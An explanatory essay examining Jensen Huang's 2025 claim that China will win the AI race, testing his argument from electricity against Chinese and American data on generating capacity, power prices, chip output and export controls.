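# Jensen Huang's 2025 remark that China will win the AI race, and the argument from electricity

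## What Huang said and what he meant by winning

On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". The AI race is the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, and people who discuss it rarely say what would count as winning. Huang, who left Nvidia on 12 November 2026, said his reasons were that power is cheap in China and that the West regulates too much. Within hours he issued a milder statement. His point about power is part of a wider argument from electricity, which is roughly that AI needs enormous amounts of power, and China has more power than the United States and adds more each year, so China will eventually run more AI.

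### Nvidia, its chips and the export controls

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that it first sold for video games. A GPU does many small calculations at once, which suits AI training because training consists largely of small calculations that can run at the same time. In a panel discussion transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that around 2010 his Stanford colleague Andrew Ng, then working at Google, was using 16,000 ordinary processors to find cats on the internet with a neural network. Dally and a colleague repeated the experiment on 48 GPUs, and the results convinced him that Nvidia should build its chips for this kind of work. Huang added on the panel that once a program runs well across the many processors inside one GPU, the same logic extends it to many GPUs and then to whole data centres.

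In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 3 December 2025, Huang said that the GPU Nvidia now builds for AI data centres weighs two tons, costs $3 million and draws 200,000 watts (CSIS, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). One gigawatt, a billion watts, would power about 5,000 of these machines, with nothing left for cooling. The industry calls the computing power they supply compute. Nvidia also writes the software that programmers use to run its chips, above all a platform called CUDA, which gives those who have built on it a reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

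The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 covered the GPUs used to train and run AI models, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell among them. One purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, is to thwart Chinese policies that put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. Nvidia responded by making a weaker chip for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for some of Nvidia's chips, which contributed to a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock, according to Fortune (2025). In July the Trump administration allowed sales of the weaker chips, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. The Chinese government then told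 Chinese companies not to buy them, and Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia must be the first company in history that both sides had banned.

The Blackwell line, Nvidia's best, stayed off limits throughout. Trump had said that he would raise it with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, when they met in South Korea on 30 October. He told reporters afterwards that he had not, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). On 4 November the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell to China "at this time", as Clifford (2025), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Not For Sale to China 'At This Time'*, reported. Huang spoke to the Financial Times the next day. (Trump did later allow sales of the H200, a less advanced chip than Blackwell, but two months after that decision Nvidia had not sold a single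 one to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).)

### The remark of 5 November

Madhumita Murgia and Cristina Criddle reported the remark for the Financial Times. Huang made it on the sidelines of the newspaper's Future of AI Summit in London, a detail that retellings often omit. Starrs and Slabaugh (2025), for instance, write in *Will China win the AI race?* that he told the summit itself. His recorded appearance there was the panel with Dally, which Murgia chaired, and nobody on it mentioned China winning.

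No recording or full transcript of the conversation on the sidelines appears to be public, so the context of Huang's remark is missing, including whatever question he was answering. CNBC could not verify the quotation independently, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang softens his 'China will win the AI race' remark* (2025), Newsio's repost of CNBC's story. The quotation is probably accurate, though, because Huang explained it on at least two later occasions and did not dispute it either time.

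The forecast, "China is going to win the AI race", has no date and no definition of winning. The other fragments the newspaper quoted are narrower than they sound when repeated alone.

Huang thought "cynicism" about AI was holding back Western countries, including Britain and the United States. He seems to have meant public mood as much as law. At CSIS a month later, he complained about people who describe AI like something from a science fiction film. He also said about 80% of Chinese people would expect AI to do more good than harm, and that the American figures would be reversed.

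Huang's phrase "50 new regulations" referred to rules that American states were considering. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* reports that Huang said these could result in fifty new regulations, presumably one for each state. The fifty rules did not exist when he spoke.

Huang's "power is free" referred to a subsidy, though it is the part of his remarks most easily misread as a claim about Chinese electricity prices in general. Beijing was lowering the energy costs of Chinese technology companies to encourage them to run Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Even for those companies "free" was an exaggeration, since Huang agreed when John Hamre, his host at CSIS, put China's energy discount for a chip company at 50%. The AFP report that ran as TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'* (2025) instead describes the subsidies as boosting China's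 drive to build semiconductors, which is a different use of electricity from running them in a data centre.

So Huang's complaint about power was partly about competition, because a subsidy for running Huawei's chips also pays companies not to run Nvidia's.

### The statement issued hours later

Late the same day, Nvidia posted a statement from Huang on X. "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI," he wrote, adding that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

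He had said it before, on the BG2 podcast in September 2025. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, Huang recounted hearing people say that China could never build AI chips, that it could not manufacture, and that it was two or three years behind. "Come on," he said. "They're nanoseconds behind us." He then said that American companies had to compete there. "Nanoseconds" was a figure of speech in an argument for selling to China, and it is useless as a measurement. Axios recalled that a week before the London remark, he had told a conference in Washington that America could lose the race but was "well ahead today". He later said at CSIS that America was "generations ahead" in chips.

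Huang's statement retracts nothing, though journalists mostly took it as a retreat. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* describes him as "walking back" the remark, and also calls the statement a hedge. The sentence about nanoseconds is compatible with the forecast, and arguably supports it, because a country can be slightly behind today and still be going to win. The hedge is in the other sentence, since calling it vital to win implies that the race isn't already lost. Mostly, Huang changed the subject. His forecast was about the future and rested on energy and regulation, while the statement is about the present gap and developers and mentions neither cause.

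He went further in person in Taiwan on 7 November, recasting the prediction as a compliment. He said he had only meant to point out China's prowess in AI, according to Wu, in *Nvidia CEO says no plans to ship 'anything' to China in standoff*. By July 2026 he was saying that there was "zero possibility" of China driving American companies out of business, in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). This is the closest he came to retracting the forecast, but it only addresses whether American companies would survive, which they could do even if China were winning the race.

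### Five layers

Hamre asked Huang about the remark at CSIS, although he misremembered it as a claim that China was already winning. "It was a very good headline," Huang replied, adding that it had left out the disclaimer. He never stated the disclaimer explicitly. Instead, he described AI as a five-layer cake and assessed the competition in each layer separately.

| Layer | Whom Huang put ahead | His grounds |
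|---|---|---|
| Energy | China | Twice as much energy as the United States, and growing while American supply is roughly flat |
| Chips | United States | "Generations ahead", with a warning against complacency |
| Infrastructure | China | An American data centre takes about three years to build; China builds far faster |
| Models | Split | The best American models lead by about six months; China is "way ahead" on open source |
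| Applications | Nobody | A risk that Americans fall behind because they distrust AI |

Huang's reasons vary a lot in quality. On infrastructure, he compared the three years it takes to build an American data centre with a quip that China "can build a hospital in a weekend", which is not a figure for Chinese data centres. On applications, he cited people's attitudes, but they can distrust a technology and still use it every day. On chips, he warned that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30%. Taken at face value, those rates would let an industry a tenth of the size catch up in volume in about five years, but he described the American lead as one of quality.

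Huang uses "open-source" loosely, to mean models that anyone can download, run and adapt. He thinks they matter because start-ups, universities and scientists depend on them. A country could therefore lead in the models that most people build on while trailing in the best ones, and he thought China was in about that position.

The scorecard doesn't support the claim that "China is going to win". It puts China ahead in two layers and the United States in one, with no clear leader in the rest, and Huang didn't say how much weight each layer should get. He told Hamre that the matter was more complicated than one simple answer. That is a fair qualification, but it undermines most of the headline claim.

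### Four ways to win

The layers help clarify what Huang meant by "winning", which his forecast left open. He has used the word in at least four ways that do not match.

If winning means having the best models, China would have to close the six-month lead that Huang estimated America had in December 2025, and then pull ahead. That seems plausible. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios described its performance as near the frontier, at much lower prices.

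Winning could also mean having the most compute, which depends on energy, chips and infrastructure. Huang saw China as ahead in power and building speed, and America as ahead in chips. This is the sense of winning in which electricity could decide the race more or less directly, provided that power is what runs short. In April 2026, Huang argued that plentiful energy can make up for weaker chips.

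At CSIS, Huang seemed to care most about who uses AI. "Whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution," he said. His precedent was electricity, which he said Britain invented and America applied faster and more broadly. Cynicism and state regulation affect this kind of winning more obviously than the price of power does, although an economy that uses AI everywhere also needs the electricity to run it.

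In his same-day statement, Huang also spoke of "winning developers worldwide". In this sense, the winner is the country whose technology everybody else builds on. At the Washington conference in October he had set a goal of 80% of the global AI market for the United States, and he often points out that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China. This measure will seem very odd to anyone who thinks the race is about the best models, because a programmer in Shanghai who writes for CUDA counts in America's favor even if the programmer's employer is training a model to beat the American ones.

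Export controls on Nvidia's chips leave China with less compute, at least for a while, and so help America keep the best models. They also send Chinese developers to Huawei. People who disagree about whether the controls are helping America win the race may both be right, because they may mean different things by winning.

Huang called the competition a "long-term, infinite race" in April 2025, and in July 2026 he rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint". If the race has no end, "going to win" can only mean being ahead at some later date, and he never said which date.

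### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia had a great deal of money at stake in which meaning of "winning" people adopted. Huang put its former share of the Chinese market at 95%. By May 2025 he put it at 50%, and by the autumn it was zero. Lim (2025), in *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*, reported his warning about what American firms would lose without access to China's $50 billion market. In August he told investors that demand there would grow by 50% a year. If America wins by having the world's developers use its technology, then Nvidia's sales in China are very nearly a measure of whether America is winning.

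Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the rest of what Huang said. It sells to the companies that build American data centres, and more power and fewer rules would let them build more. CNBC's reporter wrote that, with China frozen, Huang appeared to be turning to other matters essential to Nvidia's growth.

In September, Brad Gerstner, the investor who hosts BG2, told Huang that sceptics think he just wants to sell more chips. Huang answered that wanting America and its economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". This replaced the motive sceptics had alleged, Nvidia's revenue, with a more flattering one. His logic holds for either motive, because what a speaker stands to gain doesn't determine whether a claim is true. Someone who has sold chips in China for thirty years may well know things that disinterested people do not.

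Huang's interest does affect how much weight his bare assertion deserves. If he would have sounded the alarm whether or not China was about to win, the fact that he sounded it is little evidence that China will. His record gives some grounds for that suspicion. In November 2025, when Washington was refusing to let him sell his best chips, he said China was going to win. In July 2026, when officials were considering sanctions over Chinese models, he said Americans had nothing to fear from the models and that "free AI should be great for hardware". He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but both positions suited a company that sells chips. His forecast on its own is therefore weak evidence. The premises behind it don't depend on his word, because anyone can check how much electricity China generates, what it costs there and how long an American data centre waits for a connection.

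## China's electricity: how much, how fast and how cheap

Both governments publish detailed electricity statistics, so Huang's energy layer is the easiest part of his argument to check. The statistics cover capacity and generation, which people arguing about AI often confuse. Capacity is the most power that a plant, or all of a country's plants, can deliver at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). Generation is the electricity they produce over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours or, for a whole country, terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours.

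A plant's capacity factor is its actual generation as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The US Energy Information Administration's primer *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* treats a capacity factor of 70% or more as a sign that a plant runs nearly all the time. Solar panels fall far below that because of night and clouds.

A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. American solar farms had a capacity factor of 24.0% in 2025, according to EIA's *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*. Each gigawatt of panels therefore delivered 0.24 GW on average, and the data centre would need 1 ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2 GW, of panels. Chinese solar plants produced the equivalent of 1,088 hours at full power out of the 8,760 in a year, or 12.4%, according to *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), an industry review by the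 Chinese rating agency 联合资信. In China, the same data centre would need about 8 GW of panels. With nuclear reactors, it would need 1.1 GW in either country.

These are annual averages. The data centre has to run at night too, so it also needs batteries, a gas turbine or a grid supplied by other power plants.

### How much each country adds

The most widely repeated comparison comes from OpenAI, whose *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) put China's new capacity in 2024 at 429 GW, equal to a third of total US capacity. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, compared that with the 51 GW the United States added in a letter to the White House. China added a little over eight times as much, and OpenAI calls the difference the "electron gap".

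Both numbers are sound, but they measure different things. The American one matches the 51.2 GW in EIA's *Utility-Scale Capacity Additions, Retirements and Changes by Energy Source, 2024*. That total includes 11.2 GW in a category made up mostly of batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it, and doesn't subtract the 10.7 GW that owners retired the same year. The Chinese figure is the rise in the national total, from 2,920 to 3,349 GW, so it already accounts for closures, and China counts batteries separately. By the Chinese method, the United States added only about 29 GW, plus some rooftop solar that the American table omits. OpenAI therefore seems to have understated the gap, even though it had an incentive to make it look large.

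Official statistics support the figure of 543 GW in circulation for the generating capacity China added in 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives a total of 3,891 GW at the end of the year, 543 GW more than the total first published for 2024. The communiqué's own growth rate of 16.1% implies an increase of about 540 GW, presumably because the statisticians revised the 2024 total. The China Electricity Council, the industry's association, counts 550 GW of new plant before closures, according to Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), a machine translation of the council's annual report with a mistranslated title.

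American developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar made up 27.2 GW of that and batteries 15 GW. The headline ratio of Chinese to American additions widened to about ten to one.

The gap between Chinese and American capacity additions will probably narrow in 2026. American developers planned to add 86 GW that year, including 24 GW of batteries, although such plans tend to slip. In July the China Electricity Council still expected China to add about 400 GW, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). That would be a sharp fall from 2025. Beijing ended guaranteed prices for new wind and solar plants during 2025, which gave developers a good reason to finish projects before the change.

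### From gigawatts to kilowatt-hours

The usual objection to these comparisons is that new Chinese capacity generates much less electricity than its size suggests, because most of it is wind and solar. This is right about the absolute numbers. China's National Energy Administration counted 315 GW of new solar and 119 GW of new wind in 2025, according to PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026). Together they made up about four-fifths of the 540 GW added that year. Running at full power all year, the 540 GW would produce about 4,700 TWh, more than the United States generates, but it will probably produce about a fifth of that.

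But the same discount applies to the American additions, which are also mostly solar and batteries. The table below shows each country's 2025 additions multiplied by its own capacity factors. The American figures for wind, gas and rooftop solar come from North American Clean Energy's summary of the government data, and the capacity factors for gas and rooftop solar (about 40% and 18%) are calculated from national totals.

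| Source | China, GW added | China, expected TWh a year | US, GW added | US, expected TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 343 | 33.5 | 67 |
| Wind | 119 | 236 | 6.2 | 18 |
| Coal and gas | 91 | 378 | 5.7 | 20 |
| Hydro and nuclear | 14 | 55 | 0.1 | Under 1 |
| Batteries | Counted separately | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 539 | 1,012 | about 60 | 106 |

China's additions are nine times America's in gigawatts and about nine and a half times in terawatt-hours, so converting capacity to output barely changes China's lead. Chinese panels yield half as much as American ones, but a quarter of the American additions generate no electricity, and China also built a lot of coal-fired capacity.

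The weakest assumption in this calculation is that new coal and gas plants in China will run as much as the old ones did in 2025, when they produced 47% of what they could have at constant full power. Thermal generation (mostly coal) fell by 0.7% that year, while thermal capacity rose by 6.3%. Much of the new capacity is backup for windless evenings. Excluding coal and gas for both countries lowers the ratio to a little over seven to one.

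The ratio is lower again for actual output, at about five to one. China generated 488 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, according to Zhitongcaijing, while EIA put the increase in the Lower 48 US states at 93 TWh. The ratio is lower partly because of timing, since a solar farm that opens in December adds little to that year's generation. Generation also depends on demand, because plants don't run when nobody will buy their electricity. The five-to-one ratio therefore reflects growth in electricity use, while the ratios of seven or nine to one are closer to measuring growth in the ability to supply it. Growth in supply is more relevant to the argument about AI, though China has a very large lead on either measure.

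### Twice the energy

Huang's claim that China has twice as much energy as the United States was slightly too low, if he meant electricity. China generated 10,575 TWh in 2025. American power plants generated 4,429 TWh, and small solar panels, mostly on roofs, added 93 TWh. China's total was 2.4 times the American one, or 2.3 times if small solar is included. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) also gives 2.4. Huang's remark that American supply was "kind of flat" was fair for most of the past two decades but less so for 2025, when supply grew by 2%.

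China's population of 1.4 billion helps explain why it has twice as much energy as the United States despite its smaller economy, a gap Huang found absurd. China generates about 7,500 kWh of electricity per person, compared with about 13,000 in the United States.

Industry explains most of the rest. Chinese industry and construction used 64% of the country's electricity in 2025, whereas industrial customers in the United States bought 26% of that country's electricity. Excluding industry, China used about 3,700 TWh and the United States roughly 3,000 TWh. The categories don't match exactly, but the conclusion still holds. China's total is so large mainly because the country makes most of the world's steel, cement and aluminium, and data centres can't use a smelter's electricity unless the smelter shuts down.

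China is using the extra electricity it generates. Consumption rose by 5.0% in 2025, or about 490 TWh, as much as generation did. Electric cars, air conditioners, factories and data centres all contributed to the increase. In the official breakdown in China Information News (2026), services and households account for half of it.

What could feed AI quickly is slack in plants that already exist, and here China does look strong. Its thermal plants ran 232 fewer hours in 2025 than the year before. If they merely went back to the earlier level, they would produce about 360 TWh more, enough for some 40 data centres of 1 GW each. That power would be dirty, and it would cost whatever the coal costs, but nobody would have to build a power station for it. (American gas plants have slack too, at a capacity factor of around 40%. The difficulty there is in the hours of highest demand and in getting connected,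 which is a matter for later.)

The government's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to add another 1,500 GW of generating capacity, two-thirds of it renewable, according to Yew and Wen. That is more than the entire American fleet, which stood at 1,281 GW at the end of 2025. But it averages 300 GW a year, well below what China added in 2024 or 2025. Just meeting the plan would therefore mean a slowdown, though China has often exceeded its solar targets.

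Whether 1,500 GW would leave much for AI depends on how fast other demand grows. If total consumption keeps growing at 5% a year, China will need about 2,900 TWh more in 2030 than it used in 2025. A thousand gigawatts of wind and solar, in the proportions China built in 2025, would supply roughly 1,300 TWh of that. The other 500 GW and longer hours at existing coal plants would have to supply the rest. This is achievable, but it looks more like keeping up with demand than building spare capacity for an AI race.

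### What the power costs

Huang told Hamre that American energy was more expensive even before the 50% discount for Chinese chip companies, so "we're probably, call it, four to eight times the cost". Halving the Chinese price only doubles the ratio, so Huang must have been assuming that American power costs two to four times as much as Chinese power before any subsidy. He gave no source for that.

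The Financial Times reported on 4 November 2025, the day before Huang's remark in London, that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had begun subsidising electricity for large data centres, cutting their power bills by up to half. Only data centres running Chinese chips qualified. Companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained that Chinese chips raised their bills because the chips need more electricity for the same work. Part of the discount therefore offsets a cost that the state's own chip policy imposes, and that an American company using efficient chips does not face.

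The newspaper put the subsidised price at about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, a kilowatt-hour, and the average for American industry at about 9 cents, which is 1.6 times as much. This comparison understates the gap somewhat, because American statistics class most data centres as commercial customers, who pay about 13 cents on average. At that rate American power costs 2.3 times as much, still well short of Huang's lower figure of four. For the ratio to reach four, the subsidised Chinese price would have to be about 2 cents compared with the American industrial rate, or a little over 3 cents compared with the commercial rate.

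Huang's assumption about prices before the subsidy can be roughly checked another way. China's three grid companies took in 4.95 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Zhitongcaijing, and the country used 10.4 trillion kWh, which works out to 0.48 yuan per kWh, or just under 7 US cents. The true average is probably higher, because some factories generate their own power and pay the grid companies little for it. Seven cents is about half the American commercial rate, so the bottom of Huang's assumed range is just about defensible if one picks the averages to suit him. It is around a quarter below the American industrial rate, and neither comparison comes near to making Chinese power four times cheaper.

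These figures are all averages, and the largest operators in both countries sign private contracts that may be much cheaper. Chinese power is a lot cheaper for favoured customers in the right province, and a data centre beside a wind farm in Inner Mongolia might come closer to Huang's ratio than the averages do. But Huang was comparing the two countries. At that level, US power costing about one and a half to two and a half times as much as Chinese power fits the evidence much better than four to eight times, so he overstated the gap by a factor of two or three.

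### A "solved problem"

In August 2025 Fortune reported an influential first-hand account of China's energy supply from Rui Ma, a technology analyst who had just toured the country's AI hubs. Everywhere her group went, people took the supply for granted, and she concluded that the Chinese regard it as a solved problem. David Fishman, a consultant on the Chinese power sector, told the magazine that China keeps about twice the capacity it needs and sees data centres as a convenient way to use the excess. This astonished American developers, who spend much of their time looking for power.

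If the people building data centres in China don't worry about electricity, that is fairly direct evidence that electricity isn't stopping them, and clearer evidence than any national statistic.

Fishman's ratio also holds if all installed capacity is counted. The highest load the Chinese grid met in the summer of 2025 was about 1,508 GW, and total capacity at the end of the year was 2.6 times that. But most of the spare capacity is wind and solar, which the grid cannot count on during a still, hot evening. Without them, capacity was about 2,050 GW, before allowing for plants under repair and rivers running low. That is 1.4 times the peak, which is a comfortable margin but less than double.

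China's dependable generating capacity is not growing much faster than peak demand. The China Electricity Council expected more than 400 GW of new capacity in 2026, but only about 100 GW of *effective* capacity, meaning capacity the grid can rely on at the peak. That was roughly equal to the expected rise in peak load, according to 廖 (2026), *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*. The council also forecast tight summer supply in parts of the south-west, centre and east, with neighbouring provinces making up most of the shortfall.

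Distance may be the hardest electricity problem China has left. Three-quarters of the country's hydropower resources are in the west, along with many of its largest wind and solar bases, while most of its people and companies are in the east. To move power east, China has built more long-distance transmission than any other country. Its west-to-east lines can now carry 340 GW, according to China Services Info, but that is less than a quarter of peak load. About a fifth of the electricity the country uses crosses a provincial border. The alternative is to put data centers near the power, which subsidies in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia encourage. This works better for training models, where a delay of a few hundredths of a second doesn't matter, than for services that have to answer users in Shanghai immediately.

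Operators switch off wind and solar plants when power lines are full or demand is low, a practice called curtailment. 联合资信 lists curtailment, weaker winds and less sunshine among the reasons that Chinese solar plants ran 113 fewer hours in 2025 and wind plants 148 fewer. This is partly an opportunity for data centres, because power that would otherwise go unused ought to be cheap. In May 2025 the government began letting a wind or solar project supply a single customer over a private line. The project has to cover only 30% of the customer's use, rising to 35% by 2030, and a data centre that runs all night will buy much of the rest from the grid.

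Much of that grid power comes from coal. Thermal plants produced 60% of China's electricity in 2025. The United States got almost the same share, 58%, from fossil fuels, but mainly from gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as coal. Batteries cannot yet replace these plants at this scale. China added about 62 GW of storage in 2025, four times as much as the United States. Fully charged, those additions could supply China's average consumption for about nine minutes.

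The visitors could still be right about data centres, which are a small part of Chinese demand so far and which local officials are keen to attract. But a shortage of advanced chips could also explain their observation. A company that cannot buy enough chips will not run short of electricity to power them, so its staff would tell a visitor that energy was no problem even if the grid were only adequate.

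## Whether electricity or chips set the limit

Running AI takes both chips and electricity, so the compute a country can run is limited by whichever is in shorter supply relative to need. That input is the binding constraint, and adding more of the other doesn't increase compute until the supply of the scarcer one grows.

Suppose country A has enough chips for 10 units of compute but only enough power for 8. It runs 8 units, and some of its chips go unused. Country B has enough chips for 3 units and enough power for 40, so it runs 3. A new power station would immediately let A run more compute, but B could double its power supply and still run only 3 units.

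Chip efficiency affects only the power limit. A country can run the smaller of C and P × e, where C is the compute its chips can do, P is the power available for them and e is the compute they do per watt. If B's chips needed twice as much power for the same work, B would have enough power for 20 units instead of 40, but it would still run 3 because its chips set the limit.

### Huang's argument in full

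Huang gave the fullest version of the argument from electricity in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that China has so much energy that some of its data centres are "sitting completely empty, fully powered". Because many chips can share AI work, a country with weaker chips can get the same result by connecting four or ten times as many and using more electricity. If power is abundant and free, Huang asked, "what do you care about performance per watt for?" He concluded that 7-nanometre chips, an older generation that China can make despite the export controls, are "plenty good". He considered them essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper chips, on which companies had trained most of the models then in use.

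Huang is right that a large P makes up for a small e, but it doesn't change C. To use ten times as many chips, someone has to make ten times as many, and cheap electricity does very little to increase chip production.

Patel asked whether China could make enough chips. Huang answered that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions". Patel then raised memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory. A model has to read billions of stored numbers to produce each piece of an answer, so a chip with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Patel thought the newest memory might be almost ten times faster than what China had. Huang replied that "Huawei is a networking company" and could link chips together as Nvidia does. He added that clever algorithms can improve performance tenfold, while transistors improve by about 25% a year.

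Some evidence supports the reply about networking. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026 provides about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

However, links between chips are slower than the link between a chip and its own memory. In a group of eight Nvidia B200s, the combined memory can move 64 terabytes a second and the network 14.4, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Weaker chips have to send more of their traffic over the network, so each additional chip contributes less. ChinaTalk concludes that a country relying on huge numbers of weak chips could not train the next generation of frontier models. That seems too strong, since good software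 can keep much of the traffic local, but network traffic is still a problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch, and it went back to Nvidia.

The empty data centres Huang describes are awkward for his own case. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, relayed what he called the obvious point that if China has the energy to use unlimited chips, that is all the more reason not to sell it any. A powered data centre with no chips in it suggests a shortage of chips rather than electricity. It could also be empty because it was built in the wrong place or for customers who never came. But Patel pointed out that the founders of Chinese AI companies say a lack of compute is holding them back,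 which would be strange if the buildings were empty because they had no customers.

### China's supply of chips

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of about seven to one. (Huang told Patel that America had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, which is a wild exaggeration and also hurts his argument.)

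Other estimates of China's share differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China at about an eighth, including smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies use through the cloud. All of these estimates put China far behind the United States.

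Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* converts Epoch's ownership data to gigawatts, which raises China's share to about 11%. If that and the 5% figure describe roughly the same chips, Chinese companies' chips use about twice as much power for the same computing as the world average. This is what we would expect from Huang's argument, and China can easily supply the extra power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025. Eleven per cent of that is 3.3 GW, or 29 TWh a year, which is 0.3% of China's electricity. The country's generation grew by about 17 times that amount in 2025.

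Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in H100-equivalents, a unit analysts use that is named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, although Huang said it was shipping "millions" that year.

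Epoch says high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, sets the limit on Huawei's production. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use slower memory, and the rest depend on smuggled parts and a foreign stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

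Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. At that rate, matching Nvidia's entire 2026 output with Huawei chips would take about 48 GW before cooling, or 420 TWh a year. China added more generation than that in 2025, so Huang's premise about energy holds even in this extreme case. But matching Nvidia's output would also take 39 million Huawei chips, 26 times what the company is making.

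Smuggling is further evidence that China is short of chips, since companies with enough good chips at home would have little reason to break the law for more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

Legal imports could increase China's computing power much faster than Huawei can. Since January 2026 the US government has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in one year, a hypothetical figure, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would roughly double the 2.8 million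 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts. They would draw about 4.5 GW, and China's underused coal plants could supply several times that much.

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in compute. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones. Huang's point about algorithms explains part of this, and Chinese companies can also rent computing abroad. But compute determines how many people can use a model as well as how good it is. Patel gave the example of hacking, where a million copies of a capable model are more dangerous than a thousand. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices explain some of the difference, but it is what one would expect of a country that can train good models but cannot serve nearly as many customers.

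### Whether power limits the United States

Huang told Patel that America is "limited by energy". He thought the industry could relieve any chip shortage within two or three years, whereas power takes longer. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing.

CSIS's main evidence is how developers behave. They care most about "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait for electricity, which can reach seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. The largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already had. CSIS also argues that the American grid has no spare capacity nationally. Effective capacity, which counts gas plants at 78% of their rated capacity and solar at 13%, has stayed flat or fallen since 2010, while developers plan more than 80 GW of data centres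 by 2030.

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky (2026) gives the reasoning in another Epoch publication, *What you need to know about AI energy use*. American electricity generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, so its past growth is a poor guide to how fast supply can grow when demand rises. Electricity also costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford expensive power too.

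Both sides use xAI's data centre in Memphis as evidence. CSIS points out that xAI rented mobile gas generators, at far higher cost than a large power plant, because the grid connection would have taken too long. Ostrovsky points out that xAI brought 140 megawatts online in 122 days. Both are right, because the power shortage cost xAI a great deal of money but did not stop it.

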